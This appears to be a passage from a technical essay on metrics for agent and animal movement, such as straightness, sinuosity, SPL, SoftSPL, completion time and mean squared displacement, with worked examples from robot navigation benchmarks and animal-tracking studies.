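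The measures also support different conclusions about the harder tasks. In one task the cluster had to squeeze through a gate narrower than itself, and in another some of the discs did not respond to commands. The wave policy was 75 percent as effective with the gate as on open ground, and 56 percent as effective with unresponsive discs. PPO's net displacement was 9.1 percent of the wave policy's on open ground (the paper also gives this figure as 6.6). It rose to 25.4 percent with the gate and 26.5 percent with unresponsive discs. Shen and colleagues took this increase as a sign that learned policies can adapt better to unexpected difficulties.

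Part of the increase comes from the wave policy's decline. If its effectiveness figures refer to net displacement, PPO's own displacement about doubled with the gate and grew by about 60 percent with unresponsive discs. But in nearly every case, the learned policies hardly moved the cluster toward the goal. A gate does little harm to a policy that was not moving the cluster toward the goal, so the higher net displacement is weak evidence of adaptation.

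In a fourth task, the cluster had to push a ball to the goal, and the researchers measured the ball's movement instead of the cluster's. For each policy, the ball's total distance, net displacement and projected displacement were similar. The discs could push the ball but not pull it back, so the ball did not move back and forth with the cluster. A2C was 34 percent as effective as the wave policy, and DQN and PPO were each 9 percent as effective.

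Shen and colleagues concluded that the learned policies could steer the ball. However, the ball started next to the cluster, on the side facing the goal, so almost any push would have sent it roughly toward the goal. A harder test would start the ball to one side, where pushing it directly away from the cluster would not bring it closer to the goal.

### When straightness measures efficiency

An agent that walks 80 units to reach a goal 40 units away has a straightness of 0.5, because each unit of its path brought it half a unit closer on average. Benhamou (2004), in *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path*, showed that straightness gives an unbiased estimate of this kind of efficiency when an animal is heading for a goal. Codling and colleagues explain that the result holds both for a goal at a finite distance and for a fixed direction, which is like a goal infinitely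 far away.

Straightness does not work as a measure of random search because its value depends on how long the search lasts. A random walker's typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps, while its path length grows with the number of steps. After 100 steps, the ratio of displacement to path length is about 10/100, or 0.1. After 400 steps, it is about 20/400, or 0.05, although the agent is moving by the same rule.

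The table compares three kinds of walk with steps of length 1, using formulas given by Codling and colleagues. In the persistent walk, left and right turns are equally likely and the cosine of the turning angle averages 0.9, which corresponds to turns of about 26 degrees. In the biased walk, the agent moves an average of 0.5 units per step in a preferred direction. Each entry is the root-mean-square displacement divided by the path length, a ratio close to the average straightness.

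| Type of walk | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Persistent | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Biased | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The biased walk's straightness settles at 0.5, its true efficiency, because its displacement eventually grows in proportion to the number of steps. The persistent walk looks straighter than the biased walk over 10 steps, but over 1,000 steps its early headings have no influence on its later ones, so its straightness keeps falling toward zero.

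Straightness is risky for comparing policies when episodes end at different times. Suppose two robots wander at random, and one falls over after 25 steps while the other lasts for 100. The first will have a typical straightness of 0.2 and the second 0.1, so the robot that fell appears to navigate more efficiently. R Documentation's *Straightness of a Trajectory*, a guide to software for analysing animal paths, recommends comparing the straightness of random walks only when they have similar numbers of steps.

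Biologists have often dealt with this by deciding in advance what kind of movement they are measuring. In *Automated tracking and analysis of ant trajectories shows variation in forager exploration*, researchers used straightness for ants on established trails because they expected those ants to move in a particular direction rather than search at random. An evaluator of a navigation policy needs a similar reason to expect directed movement, because an agent that runs in a straight line scores 1 even if it has no destination.

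For random search, Benhamou proposed a measure called sinuosity, which does not depend on the number of steps. If every step has length $\ell$, left and right turns are equally likely, and the cosine of the turning angle averages $c$, the sinuosity is

$$S = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\ell\,\frac{1 + c}{1 - c}}}$$

Higher sinuosity means a more winding path. With steps of length 1, the random walk has a sinuosity of 2 and the persistent walk 0.46, whether the agent takes 100 steps or 1,000. But the measure can be badly wrong for loops. The circler goes straight ahead four times out of five and otherwise turns 90 degrees, so its average cosine is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.67, which would indicate a fairly direct path. The formula doesn't apply to the circler because it always turns the same way.

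In *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, Renault, Rantier and colleagues (2025) used both measures on 48 beetles from an invasive population in the Kerguelen Islands. They followed each beetle across a beach for up to 35 minutes and traced its path in the sand. Beetles from recently invaded areas walked farther and turned less sharply than those from the site where people first introduced the species. If the beetles were searching at random, walking farther would itself have lowered their straightness, so straightness alone could have hidden the difference in turning.

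Another solution is to measure straightness over stretches of fixed length. *Collective search in ants* calculates it for the 40 millimetres of path around each recorded point, so every value has the same denominator. *A new multi-scale measure for analysing animal movement data* (Postlethwaite, Brown and Dennis, 2013) calculates straightness for segments of every possible duration, which shows how straight a path is at each time scale.

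Measuring straightness over segments of different lengths would separate the circler from the random walker. Over 5 steps, the circler's straightness averages about 0.82 and the random walker's about 0.40. Over 20 steps, the circler scores exactly 0 because it has completed a lap, while the random walker still averages about 0.20. An evaluator could also tell from the drop to zero how long each lap takes, which the single value for the whole path does not show.

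### Where distance from the start misleads

When a task requires an agent to return to its start, a perfect trip has a net displacement of zero, the same as not leaving at all. Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, tested a wheeled robot whose controller imitates the way desert ants learn the surroundings of their nest. The robot left a marked nest, explored and then returned. Maximum displacement was a much better measure of the robot's development, rising from an average of 4.21 metres on the first trip to 15.22 metres from the fifth trip onward.

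Total distance rose less, from 34.49 to 62.02 metres, so the later trips were also more direct. A natural measure of directness for a round trip is twice the maximum displacement divided by the path length, which equals 1 for a straight journey out and back. The averages reported by Misiek and colleagues give 0.24 for the first trip and 0.49 for the later ones, almost the same as their own straightness scores of 0.248 and 0.485.

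Patrols are a similar case. If the designer of the running example had wanted a guard that passes the checkpoint at regular intervals, the circler would do its job perfectly, with a net displacement and straightness of zero. The evaluator would have to count visits, because maximum displacement would not distinguish a patrol from an agent that goes to the checkpoint once and stays there.

Walls limit an agent's displacement however well it moves. An agent that starts at the centre of a circular arena with a radius of 10 units can't have a net displacement above 10. After 100 steps of length 1, its straightness can't exceed 0.1, the typical value for a random walker on an open plane after as many steps. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites in a circular arena, reduces this problem by calculating straightness over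 5-second windows and averaging the results.

In a maze, even the shortest route may have a low straightness. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor with two 8-metre arms joined by a 4-metre passage. It has to travel 20 metres to reach the other end, which is only 4 metres from the start in a straight line, so its straightness can be at most 0.2. An agent that went down the first arm and stopped would have a net displacement of 8 metres and a straightness of 1.

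Distance from the origin can also be misleading in mazes. Farama Foundation's *ant maze* describes tasks in which the Ant robot has to reach a goal in a maze, some with both a random starting position and a random goal. If the robot starts 8 metres from the origin and doesn't move, its net displacement is zero but its distance from the origin is 8 metres. If it crosses to the point directly opposite, 8 metres from the origin on the other side, its net displacement is 16 metres but its distance from the origin is still 8 metres. Evaluators can avoid the problem by recording the starting position in each episode and subtracting it from later positions.

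Recording positions less often shortens the measured path, as in the circler's case, but doesn't change net displacement as long as the evaluator records the first and last positions, so straightness can come out too high. If an evaluator records the random walker only every 10 steps, its measured path length falls from 100 to about 28 and its straightness rises from about 0.09 to about 0.32. The measured maximum displacement can also be too low if the agent reaches its farthest point between two records.

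Animal studies record positions at very different intervals. *Balancing Food, Heat and Predation Risk* used satellite positions of African herbivores taken every 5 minutes and compared displacement with path length over 4-hour blocks. *Quantifying animal movement for caching foragers* used positions of cougars taken every 4 hours. A cougar often leaves its stored prey to rest and then comes back to feed, so a whole trip might appear as only one or two positions away from the prey. The cougar study also divided path length by displacement instead of the reverse. This ratio is infinite for any trip that ends exactly where it began, however direct the trip was.

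Very short intervals can cause the opposite error, because every recorded position contains some measurement error. The robot tested by Misiek and colleagues travelled 2 to 3 centimetres between positions recorded a tenth of a second apart, while the median accuracy of its satellite positioning was 1.4 centimetres. If such errors vary independently between readings, they add false zigzags to the path and make it look less straight than it was. The measured path length would grow even if the robot stood still.

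## Progress toward a known goal

An agent that travels straight to the goal and one that travels straight elsewhere both have a straightness of 1. An evaluator can distinguish them by including the goal's position in the calculation. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how they score agents that overshoot, take detours or pass the goal without stopping.

### Projected displacement, progress and final distance

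Projected displacement, the part along the line from the start to the goal, is

$$P = (x_T - x_0) \cdot \frac{g - x_0}{\lVert g - x_0 \rVert}$$

Projected displacement is the component of an agent's displacement along the unit vector from its start to the goal. If an agent ends 3 units east and 4 units north of its start and the goal lies due east of the start, its projected displacement is 3, because the movement north doesn't count.

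With straight-line distances, progress is

$$\lVert g - x_0 \rVert - \lVert g - x_T \rVert$$

The second term is the final distance to the goal, which researchers often report by itself as "navigation error" or "endpoint error". The table lists all three measures for the example agents, whose goal is 40 units east of the start.

| Agent | Projected displacement | Final distance to goal | Straight-line progress |
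|---|---|---|---|
| Arriver | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Circler | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Random walker (average) | 0 | about 40.6 | about −0.6 |
| Straight runner | 0 | 107.7 | −67.7 |

The random walker's projected displacement averages zero because it is as likely to step west as east, but its distance from the goal increases slightly on average. The start lies on a circle of radius 40 centred on the goal, and a step due north or south from there ends just outside the circle. The average increase is about 1/160 of a unit per step, or 0.6 units over 100 steps, and the walker ends nearer to the goal in about 46 percent of episodes. The increase is larger when the goal is closer. A walker that started 10 units away and kept going for 100 steps would end about 2.8 units farther from the goal on average.

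Projected displacement and progress give different values for the straight runner because it moved at right angles to the line between the start and the goal. They also differ when an agent overshoots: one that walks 80 units east, passing the goal halfway, has a projected displacement of 80 and progress of zero. Projected displacement therefore suits a task such as crawling as far as possible in one direction, while progress suits a task with a destination.

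Final distance does not account for where the agent started. An agent that ends 5 units from the goal has made a lot of progress if it started 50 units away, but none if it started 5 units away. None of the three measures depends on the route between the first and last positions.

### The chemotactic index

Cell biologists face a similar problem when they study chemotaxis, the movement of cells toward or away from a chemical source. Hu, Becker and Willits (2023), in *Quantification of cell migration*, define the chemotactic index as the distance a cell travels in the direction of the source divided by its path length. In the notation used here,

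$$CI = \frac{P}{L} = \frac{D}{L}\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the cell's displacement and the direction of the source. The index runs from −1, for a cell that moves straight away from the source, to 1, for a cell that moves straight toward it. The right-hand side shows that it is the straightness index multiplied by a number for how well the cell aimed. For the agent that walks 3 units east and then 4 north toward a goal in the east, straightness is 5/7, or 0.71, and the cosine is 0.6, so the index is 0.43.

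An agent that reaches the goal scores 1. An agent that circles back to where it started and one that runs a long way straight in an irrelevant direction both score 0, so an evaluator also needs the straightness index to tell them apart. This score also treats the goal as a direction rather than a place, so it does not penalise an agent for running past the goal.

Short tracks can produce a high index by chance. The random walker's index averages zero, but its typical size is about 0.22 after 10 steps and 0.07 after 100. Hu and colleagues note that the index depends on both the total duration and the interval between recorded positions. They recommend an interval shorter than the time a cell typically keeps its heading.

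### Straight-line and geodesic distance

In a building, an agent may first have to move away from its goal to reach it. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0), its goal is at (10, 0), and there is a wall between them. The only route goes 10 units up, 10 across and 10 down, so the geodesic distance is 30. The table shows the progress of an agent that makes no mistakes.

| Correct steps | Position | Straight-line progress | Geodesic progress |
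|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (0, 10) | −4.1 | 10 |
| 20 | (10, 10) | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 |

An agent that stops after 10 correct steps scores lower on straight-line progress than one that never moved. An agent that stops after 20 steps, two-thirds of the way along the route, scores the same as one that never moved. Geodesic progress rises by 1 with every correct step.

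Straight-line distance can also make an agent look closer to the goal than it is. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a report by a working group of navigation researchers, recommends geodesic distance because an agent may be near the goal in a straight line but have a wall in the way. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), however, defines navigation error as a straight-line distance. It covers agents that follow instructions such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink", and counts an episode as a success if the error is below a threshold, typically 3 metres. With a 3-metre threshold, an agent that stops in the wrong room, 2 metres from the goal through a wall, counts as successful.

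Straight-line distance can be calculated from two positions alone, while geodesic distance also requires a map of where the agent can go. Simulators often provide this map, but an evaluator working in a real building has to construct it, and any error in the map becomes an error in measured progress.

### Success weighted by path length

Progress in a single episode doesn't show whether the agent took an efficient route. To combine arrival with efficiency, Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, which became a standard measure in embodied navigation. SPL is the average over all episodes of

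$$S\,\frac{\ell}{\max(L, \ell)}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell$ is the geodesic distance from the start to the goal, and $L$ is the agent's path length. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 when an agent stops just inside the success radius and so travels slightly less than $\ell$.

To succeed, the agent must signal that it has finished while it is close enough to the goal, by default within twice its body width. Anderson and colleagues insisted on the signal because an agent that merely passes through the goal may not have recognised it.

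Unlike straightness, SPL does not fall when a maze forces the agent to take a detour. If the start and goal are 10 units apart and the shortest route around the wall is 30 units, an agent that takes this route has a straightness of only 0.33 but an SPL of 1.

An SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent took the shortest route but reached the goal in only half of the episodes, or that it always reached the goal but walked twice as far as necessary. Reporting the success rate alongside SPL resolves this ambiguity, but not the harder problem that SPL gives every failure the same score. The circler, the random walker and the straight runner all score 0, although the straight runner ended 68 units farther from the goal than the circler. Anderson and colleagues suggested also reporting the final distance to the goal, in metres or as a fraction of $\ell$.

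### Partial credit and near misses

SoftSPL replaces the all-or-nothing success term with the fraction of the distance that the agent covered. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated training environments, defines it as the average over all episodes of

$$\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d}{\ell}\right)\frac{\ell}{\max(L, \ell)}$$

where $d$ is the final geodesic distance to the goal. An agent that stops after 10 correct steps of the 30-unit route scores 0.33, while its SPL is 0.

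The floor at zero hides movement away from the goal, so the straight runner and the circler still tie. It also stops the random walker's unlucky episodes from offsetting its lucky ones, so its average SoftSPL is about 0.025 even though its average progress is slightly negative. A small positive score is therefore not good evidence that an agent tends to approach its goal.

SoftSPL can rank agents in the opposite order from their success rates. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* tested versions of the Qwen3.5 vision-language model on finding objects in generated outdoor scenes. Without memory of earlier attempts, the largest version succeeded in 22.56 percent of episodes and had a SoftSPL of 0.078, while the smallest succeeded in 0.24 percent and had a SoftSPL of 0.108.

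A likely reason is that SoftSPL charges for long paths but not for stopping early. Dividing the larger model's SPL by its success rate gives 0.35, so its successful routes were often much longer than necessary. An agent that takes a few steps toward the goal and then stops pays no such penalty. (The scores of a mid-sized version are hard to interpret, because the paper prints identical values for SoftSPL and for a separate path-matching score.)

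Partial credit is still reasonable in this experiment because the farther goals were out of reach. Agents had 40 steps of at most 0.25 metres, so they could travel no more than 10 metres, but the shortest route to a goal could be as long as 20 metres. SPL is 0 for episodes with unreachable goals however well the agent moved, while SoftSPL and geodesic progress can still show whether the agent got closer to the goal.

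Another type of near miss occurs when an agent reaches the goal but doesn't stop there. Oracle success counts an episode as successful if the agent was close enough at any time:

$$\min_t \lVert x_t - g \rVert \le d_{\text{th}}$$

Here $d_{\text{th}}$ is the success radius, and the oracle success rate is the share of episodes that meet the condition. Wang and colleagues interpret a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success as a sign that the agent struggles to learn when to stop. The photograph-finding agent that kept entering and leaving the goal radius would have shown such a gap. But oracle success discards everything after the closest approach, and an agent that wanders long enough in a small building may pass near the goal by chance.

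The next table applies these measures to six agents in the wall example. A dead-end corridor leads away from the start, so that an agent can also go the wrong way.

| Behaviour | Geodesic progress | SPL | SoftSPL | Oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route and stops | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives after walking 60 units | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stops after 10 correct steps | 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
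| Reaches the goal, then walks back to the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks 10 units into the dead end | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only geodesic progress distinguishes the last two agents, but it can't distinguish the first two. Only oracle success distinguishes the agent that turned back at the goal from the one that never moved.

### Direction, route and end point

An agent can head in the right direction and still finish far from the goal because it misjudges the distance. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* scores direction and endpoint separately. Direction accuracy measures how well the overall direction of movement and rotation matches a reference, and endpoint error measures how far the agent finishes from the reference's end point. Gemini-3.5, a general-purpose model, had the best direction accuracy, at 72.4, but its endpoint error was 54.7 movement units. A much smaller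 model trained on the paper's dataset scored 72.0 for direction, with an endpoint error of 35.6.

The difference was larger when they trained their model further for one game. Its endpoint error fell from 48.9 to 13.4, while its direction accuracy slipped from 84.4 to 82.8. This training was partly meant to teach the model how far each action would move it in that game. The figures are consistent with this, since an agent that already chooses roughly the right directions can finish much closer by learning how far to go.

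The usual path-matching score, which researchers report alongside endpoint error, is normalised dynamic time warping, or nDTW. The calculation pairs points on the agent's path with points on a reference route, keeping both in order, and adds up the distances between the paired points. Of all the possible pairings, it uses the one with the smallest total, $\text{DTW}$. For one episode,

$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}}{|R|\,d_{\text{th}}}\right)$$

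where $|R|$ is the number of points on the reference route. Suppose an agent walks exactly parallel to the reference, always 3 metres to one side. With a success radius of 3 metres and one pair per reference point, it scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

If the agent took an equally short corridor, the low score may still be appropriate when the instruction specifies a route ("go past the lounge, then return to the corridor"), but it makes little sense when the agent only has to arrive. Scores from different papers may also not be comparable. For example, *SIMWORLD STUDIO* uses a constant of 5 in place of the success radius, which would raise the parallel walker's score to 0.55.

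### Completion time instead of path length

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) argues that SPL rewards the wrong behaviour in robots that can drive along a curve. The shortest path passes close to every corner, and a robot may have to stop and turn on the spot to follow it. A wider curve is longer but can be faster. SPL also ignores pauses and turns on the spot, because they add no length to the path. A robot that turns at 10 degrees per second needs 9 seconds to turn through a right angle. At 0.25 metres per second, it could have driven 2.25 metres in that time.

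Their alternative compares times:

$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T^*}{\max(C, T^*)}$$

Here $C$ is the agent's completion time and $T^*$ is the shortest time in which a robot with the same speed limits and ways of moving could reach the goal. The evaluator averages the scores across episodes.

One study compared agents that could only drive straight or turn on the spot with agents that could turn while driving. All had the same maximum speeds. In the simulated episodes that every agent completed, the agents that could turn while driving scored 88 to 94 out of 100 on SCT (success weighted by completion time), and the others scored about 72. On SPL (success weighted by path length), the agents that could turn while driving scored lower, at about 90 to 92, compared with 95 for the others.

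A test on a real robot in an apartment gave a similar result. On average, the curving agent took 48 seconds and travelled 7.0 metres, while the other took 74 seconds and travelled 6.8 metres. The curving agent scored higher on SCT (57 to 37) but slightly lower on SPL (89 to 91). Each agent made only three runs on each of two routes, so the small difference in SPL could be due to chance, but the difference in time is much clearer.

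The reward used in training also matters. Yokoyama and colleagues first rewarded every reduction in geodesic distance, then tried phasing this reward out during training, leaving a small penalty per step and a reward for arriving. With this change, one curving agent's SCT rose from 82 to 89 and its success rate from 93 to 99 percent. They suggest that the original reward taught agents to follow the shortest path even when another was faster.

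SCT is harder to compute than SPL because the evaluator needs the fastest possible time for a particular robot. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a planning algorithm to estimate it. They rejected the simpler option of averaging completion times because the average would depend on the size of the test buildings. They used the curving robot's fastest time as the benchmark for every agent. If each type of robot had its own benchmark, a slow design could score well by coming close to its own fastest time. Like SPL, SCT gives every failure a score of zero.

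### Mazes with new goals and new maps

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) asked whether an agent that had found a goal once could use what it had learned to return faster. Their agents saw a maze from a first-person view and had 1,200 steps per episode. An agent that reached the goal received a reward of 10, then reappeared at a starting point and could look for the same goal again. Small rewards of 1 were scattered around the maze to encourage exploration.

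The study used two ratios. Let $\tau_k$ be the step on which the agent reached the goal for the $k$th time, and $n$ the number of times it did so. The latency ratio compares the first search with the average later trip:

$$\text{Latency ratio} = \frac{(n-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_n - \tau_1}$$

An agent that first reaches the goal at step 300 and then again at steps 400, 500 and 600 has a latency ratio of 3. Distance-inefficiency is the total length of the later trips divided by the total length of the shortest routes for those trips. A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest route each time, and 2 means it walked twice as far as necessary. The measure excludes the first search and is undefined if the agent never returns to the goal.

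Dhiman and colleagues varied whether the goal, the starting point and the maze stayed the same. They tested the agents on ten mazes, with 100 episodes in each.

| Goal | Starting point | Maze | Latency ratio | Distance-inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | near 1 | near 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | near 1 | near 1 |
| New each episode | Fixed | Fixed | above 1 | above 1 |
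| New each episode | Random | Fixed | above 1 | above 1 |
| New each episode | Random | Drawn from 1,000 in training | near 1 | well above 1 |

A latency ratio near 1 means opposite things at the top and bottom of the table. With a fixed goal, the agents had learned its location during training and took nearly the shortest route from the beginning, so they had little room to improve. With 1,000 training mazes, they did no better after finding the goal than before. Distance-inefficiency distinguishes the two cases. In the middle rows, agents returned faster once they had found the goal, but they didn't take the shortest route.

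The researchers also tested agents on 100 mazes outside the 1,000 used in training, and found no measurable sign that the agents used what they had learned about the layout. The average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off, so someone who looked only at reward might have concluded that the agents had learned to navigate unfamiliar mazes. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned a general way of exploring.

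Results from two simple maps, each with two routes to the goal, support this interpretation. On one, a square loop, agents took the shorter route in 50.4 percent of cases (±12.8) and tended to set off in whichever direction they were facing. On the other, they took the shorter route in 42.6 percent of cases, but the margin of ±35.1 is too wide to conclude much.

The study tested a single algorithm, simplified from one published in 2017, and agents have since done much better on a related task. Yokoyama and colleagues' agents reached the goal in 93 to 99 percent of episodes in simulated buildings they had not trained in. Those agents received the distance and direction of the goal at every step, whereas the maze agents had to discover where it was. Evaluators relocate the goal because an agent could have produced the near-perfect routes in the top rows by repeating what it did in training.

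### Agents that answer without arriving

According to Wang and colleagues, the best instruction-following agents now succeed in more than 85 percent of episodes in idealised simulations of unfamiliar buildings. Performance on physical robots is lower. In Wang and colleagues' own tests across ten real scenes, a method that used a single model to choose the robot's movements from camera images succeeded in 22 percent of episodes, compared with 61 percent in simulation. A system that chose intermediate destinations and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded in 51 percent of real episodes.

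The survey defines nine measures, including navigation error, SPL, oracle success and nDTW. None subtracts the final distance from the starting distance, so none directly measures progress. A fall in the success rate from 61 to 22 percent could mean that robots set off in the wrong direction or that they stopped a metre short.

*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) records progress separately, as "distance reduction". It audits embodied question answering, in which an agent moves through a building and then answers questions about what it saw. The test had 200 episodes in simulated houses, with 800 multiple-choice questions. The reference routes passed through one, two, three or at least four rooms, with 50 episodes of each kind. The agent had to come within 1.5 metres of a particular object and have it sufficiently visible in its camera image.

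The researchers kept the questions the same and varied the evidence available to the model. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. Random guessing would give 33.0 percent.

| Evidence available to the model | Targets reached | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | no navigation | 39.0% |
| Question, options and name of the target room | no navigation | 45.4% |
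| Images from the model's own navigation | 0 of 200 | 45.5% |
| Selected images from a replay of the reference route | all 198 scored | 57.4% |

When the model navigated for itself, it never reached the target, and it answered almost exactly as well as when it had no images. Its positions would have revealed a problem, but a check of its output would not have, because all of its actions were in the correct format. It travelled 1.03 metres on average, while the reference routes averaged 6.6 metres in the one-room episodes and 22.9 metres in those with the most rooms. In 172 episodes, the software stopped the model because it was stuck.

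In one episode from a pilot run, the answers depended little on movement. The model took eight actions without changing its position and ended 4.57 metres from the target. In the replay, the agent travelled 10.75 metres and reached the target. Both answered the same two questions correctly. One was whether a toilet had been visible in the kitchen, which the model could guess without moving.

Garg and colleagues also tested MomaGraph-R1, a model that maps the objects in view and their relations before it chooses an action. It too reached none of the 200 targets, so its SPL was 0, the same as for an agent that chose actions at random and one that stopped immediately. Its average distance reduction was 0.17 metres, a small gain given that every target was at least 2.25 metres away at the start. Its average path was 0.46 metres, only about two short steps, so the ratio of the two averages, 0.37,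 is less impressive than the same chemotactic index would be over a long track. The formula for distance reduction also doesn't specify whether the distances are straight-line or geodesic, and the two can differ when walls block the way.

The replay's 12-point advantage is only a rough measure of the value of arriving. In 69 of the 116 questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images supplied equalled the correct answer, so a model could do well by counting images. For questions about whether an object had disappeared from view, the selected images often left out the moment that settled the answer. On those questions, the model that navigated for itself scored 61.8 percent and the replay scored 39.6 percent.

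The test's design may also have contributed to the navigation failure. The software ended an episode after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. The model saw only its current view when it chose each action and had no record of earlier views. Garg and colleagues ran each condition once and attribute the outcome to both the model and the test's rules.

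## Spread across episodes and growth over time

An agent that starts every episode in the same place can still end in different places. Over many episodes, an evaluator can measure the agent's average final position and how widely its final positions scatter around that average. The mean squared displacement combines the two in one number. It is the usual measure of how far random motion spreads, but a policy that always goes to one place and a policy that wanders can have the same value.

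### Drift and endpoint variance

Write $d = x_T - x_0$ for the displacement vector of one episode, and use angle brackets for an average over episodes. The mean squared displacement is $\langle \lVert d \rVert^2 \rangle$. The drift is the mean displacement vector, $m = \langle d \rangle$. Each episode's displacement is the drift plus a deviation from it, $d = m + (d - m)$, so its squared length is

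$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \lVert m \rVert^2 + 2\,m \cdot (d - m) + \lVert d - m \rVert^2$$

The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears when the evaluator averages over episodes:

$$\langle \lVert d \rVert^2 \rangle = \lVert m \rVert^2 + \langle \lVert d - m \rVert^2 \rangle$$

The last term is the total endpoint variance, which is the sum of the variances of the east and north coordinates. The mean squared displacement is therefore the squared length of the drift plus this variance. The table shows three policies with a mean squared displacement of 400.

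| Policy | Length of drift | Squared drift | Endpoint variance | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ends 20 units east | 20 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Ends 20 units north, east, south or west, with equal chances | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Ends 16 units east on average, with some scatter | 16 | 256 | 144 | 400 |

All three have a typical (root-mean-square) displacement of 20 units, so reporting only that figure doesn't distinguish them. Reporting the drift and the variance separately requires no extra data.

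The measured drift is misleadingly large when there are few episodes. If the true drift is zero and the endpoint variance is $V$, the squared length of the measured drift over $N$ episodes averages $V/N$. The second policy in the table has no preferred direction, but its measured drift would typically be 10 units over 4 episodes and 2 units over 100.

The two numbers also don't describe the shape of the scatter. Suppose an agent reaches the goal at (40, 0) in half of its episodes and never leaves the start in the other half. Its drift is 20 units east and its endpoint variance is 400, but no episode ends near that point. A plot of the final positions would show the two clusters.

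### Growth with the number of steps

An evaluator can also calculate the mean squared displacement after 10 steps, 100 steps and so on, to see how fast it grows. The displacement after $n$ steps is the sum of the step vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each assumed to have length 1. The squared displacement is then the sum of the dot products $u_i \cdot u_j$ over all $n^2$ ordered pairs of steps, including each step paired with itself.

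In a random walk of $n$ unit steps, the directions of different steps are independent, so their dot products average zero. Only the product of each step with itself contributes, which makes the mean squared displacement $n$. In steady motion along a line, every pair of steps contributes 1, so the squared displacement is $n^2$.

A biased walk with independent headings has both kinds of growth. As Benhamou explains in *Dynamic Approach to Space and Habitat Use Based on Biased Random Bridges* (2011), the mean position moves in the preferred direction at a constant speed, while the variance around the mean also grows in proportion to time. If the agent moves an average of $b$ units per step in that direction, its mean squared displacement is

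$$b^2 n^2 + (1 - b^2)\,n$$

The first term is the squared drift and the second is the endpoint variance. The drift term grows faster, so it eventually dominates even when the bias is weak, but this can take a long time. With $b = 0.05$, the drift after 100 steps is 5 units and the mean squared displacement is about 125, compared with 100 for a random walk. After 1,000 steps, the mean squared displacement is about 3,500, compared with 1,000.

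In a persistent walk where left and right turns are equally likely and the cosine of the turning angle averages $c$, two steps that are $k$ apart have an average product of $c^k$. There are $2(n - k)$ ordered pairs at that separation, so the mean squared displacement is

$$n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,c^k = \frac{n(1+c)}{1-c} - \frac{2c\,(1-c^n)}{(1-c)^2}$$

*Mechanistic modelling of COVID-19 and the impact of lockdowns* (Ahmed, Ansari et al., 2021) gives a general version of this formula for steps of varying length, as part of a model of how people move and infect one another. Setting $c = 0$ gives $n$, the value for a random walk, and the walk approaches a straight line as $c$ approaches 1.

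With $c = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, the first term is 1,900 and the second is 180, so the mean squared displacement is 1,720 and the typical displacement is about 41.5 units. The goal in the running example is 40 units from the start, so an agent with no goal typically gets as far away as one that reaches the goal. The two differ in direction, because the persistent walker has no drift and so all of its mean squared displacement is endpoint variance.

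Evaluators often summarise growth with an exponent $\alpha$, where the mean squared displacement after $n$ steps is proportional to $n^\alpha$. Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the mean squared displacement by $2^\alpha$. The table gives the mean squared displacement of four walks and, in brackets, the exponent calculated by doubling $n$ from that point. The persistent walk has $c = 0.9$ and the biased walk has $b = 0.5$.

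| Type of walk | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 (1.00) | 100 (1.00) | 1,000 (1.00) |
| Persistent | 73 (1.61) | 1,720 (1.07) | 18,820 (1.01) |
| Biased | 33 (1.82) | 2,575 (1.98) | 250,750 (2.00) |
| Steady | 100 (2.00) | 10,000 (2.00) | 1,000,000 (2.00) |

Over 10 to 20 steps, the persistent and biased walks have similar exponents. Over longer periods, the persistent walk's exponent falls toward 1 and the biased walk's rises toward 2. An exponent well above 1 in a short recording is therefore poor evidence that the agent is drawn in a particular direction. An evaluator needs a recording much longer than the time over which the agent's steps stay correlated. With $c = 0.9$, the average product of two steps is still 0.35 when they are 10 steps apart, but only 0.005 when they are 50 apart.

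Some walks keep an exponent between 1 and 2 indefinitely. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of Lévy walks, which consist mostly of short steps with an occasional very long one. They also note that the mean squared displacement is infinite if the chance of long steps falls off slowly enough with length. An average over a finite number of episodes would then depend mainly on the few longest steps. A robot with a maximum speed can't have an infinite mean squared displacement, but its average may still depend heavily on a few unusually long runs.

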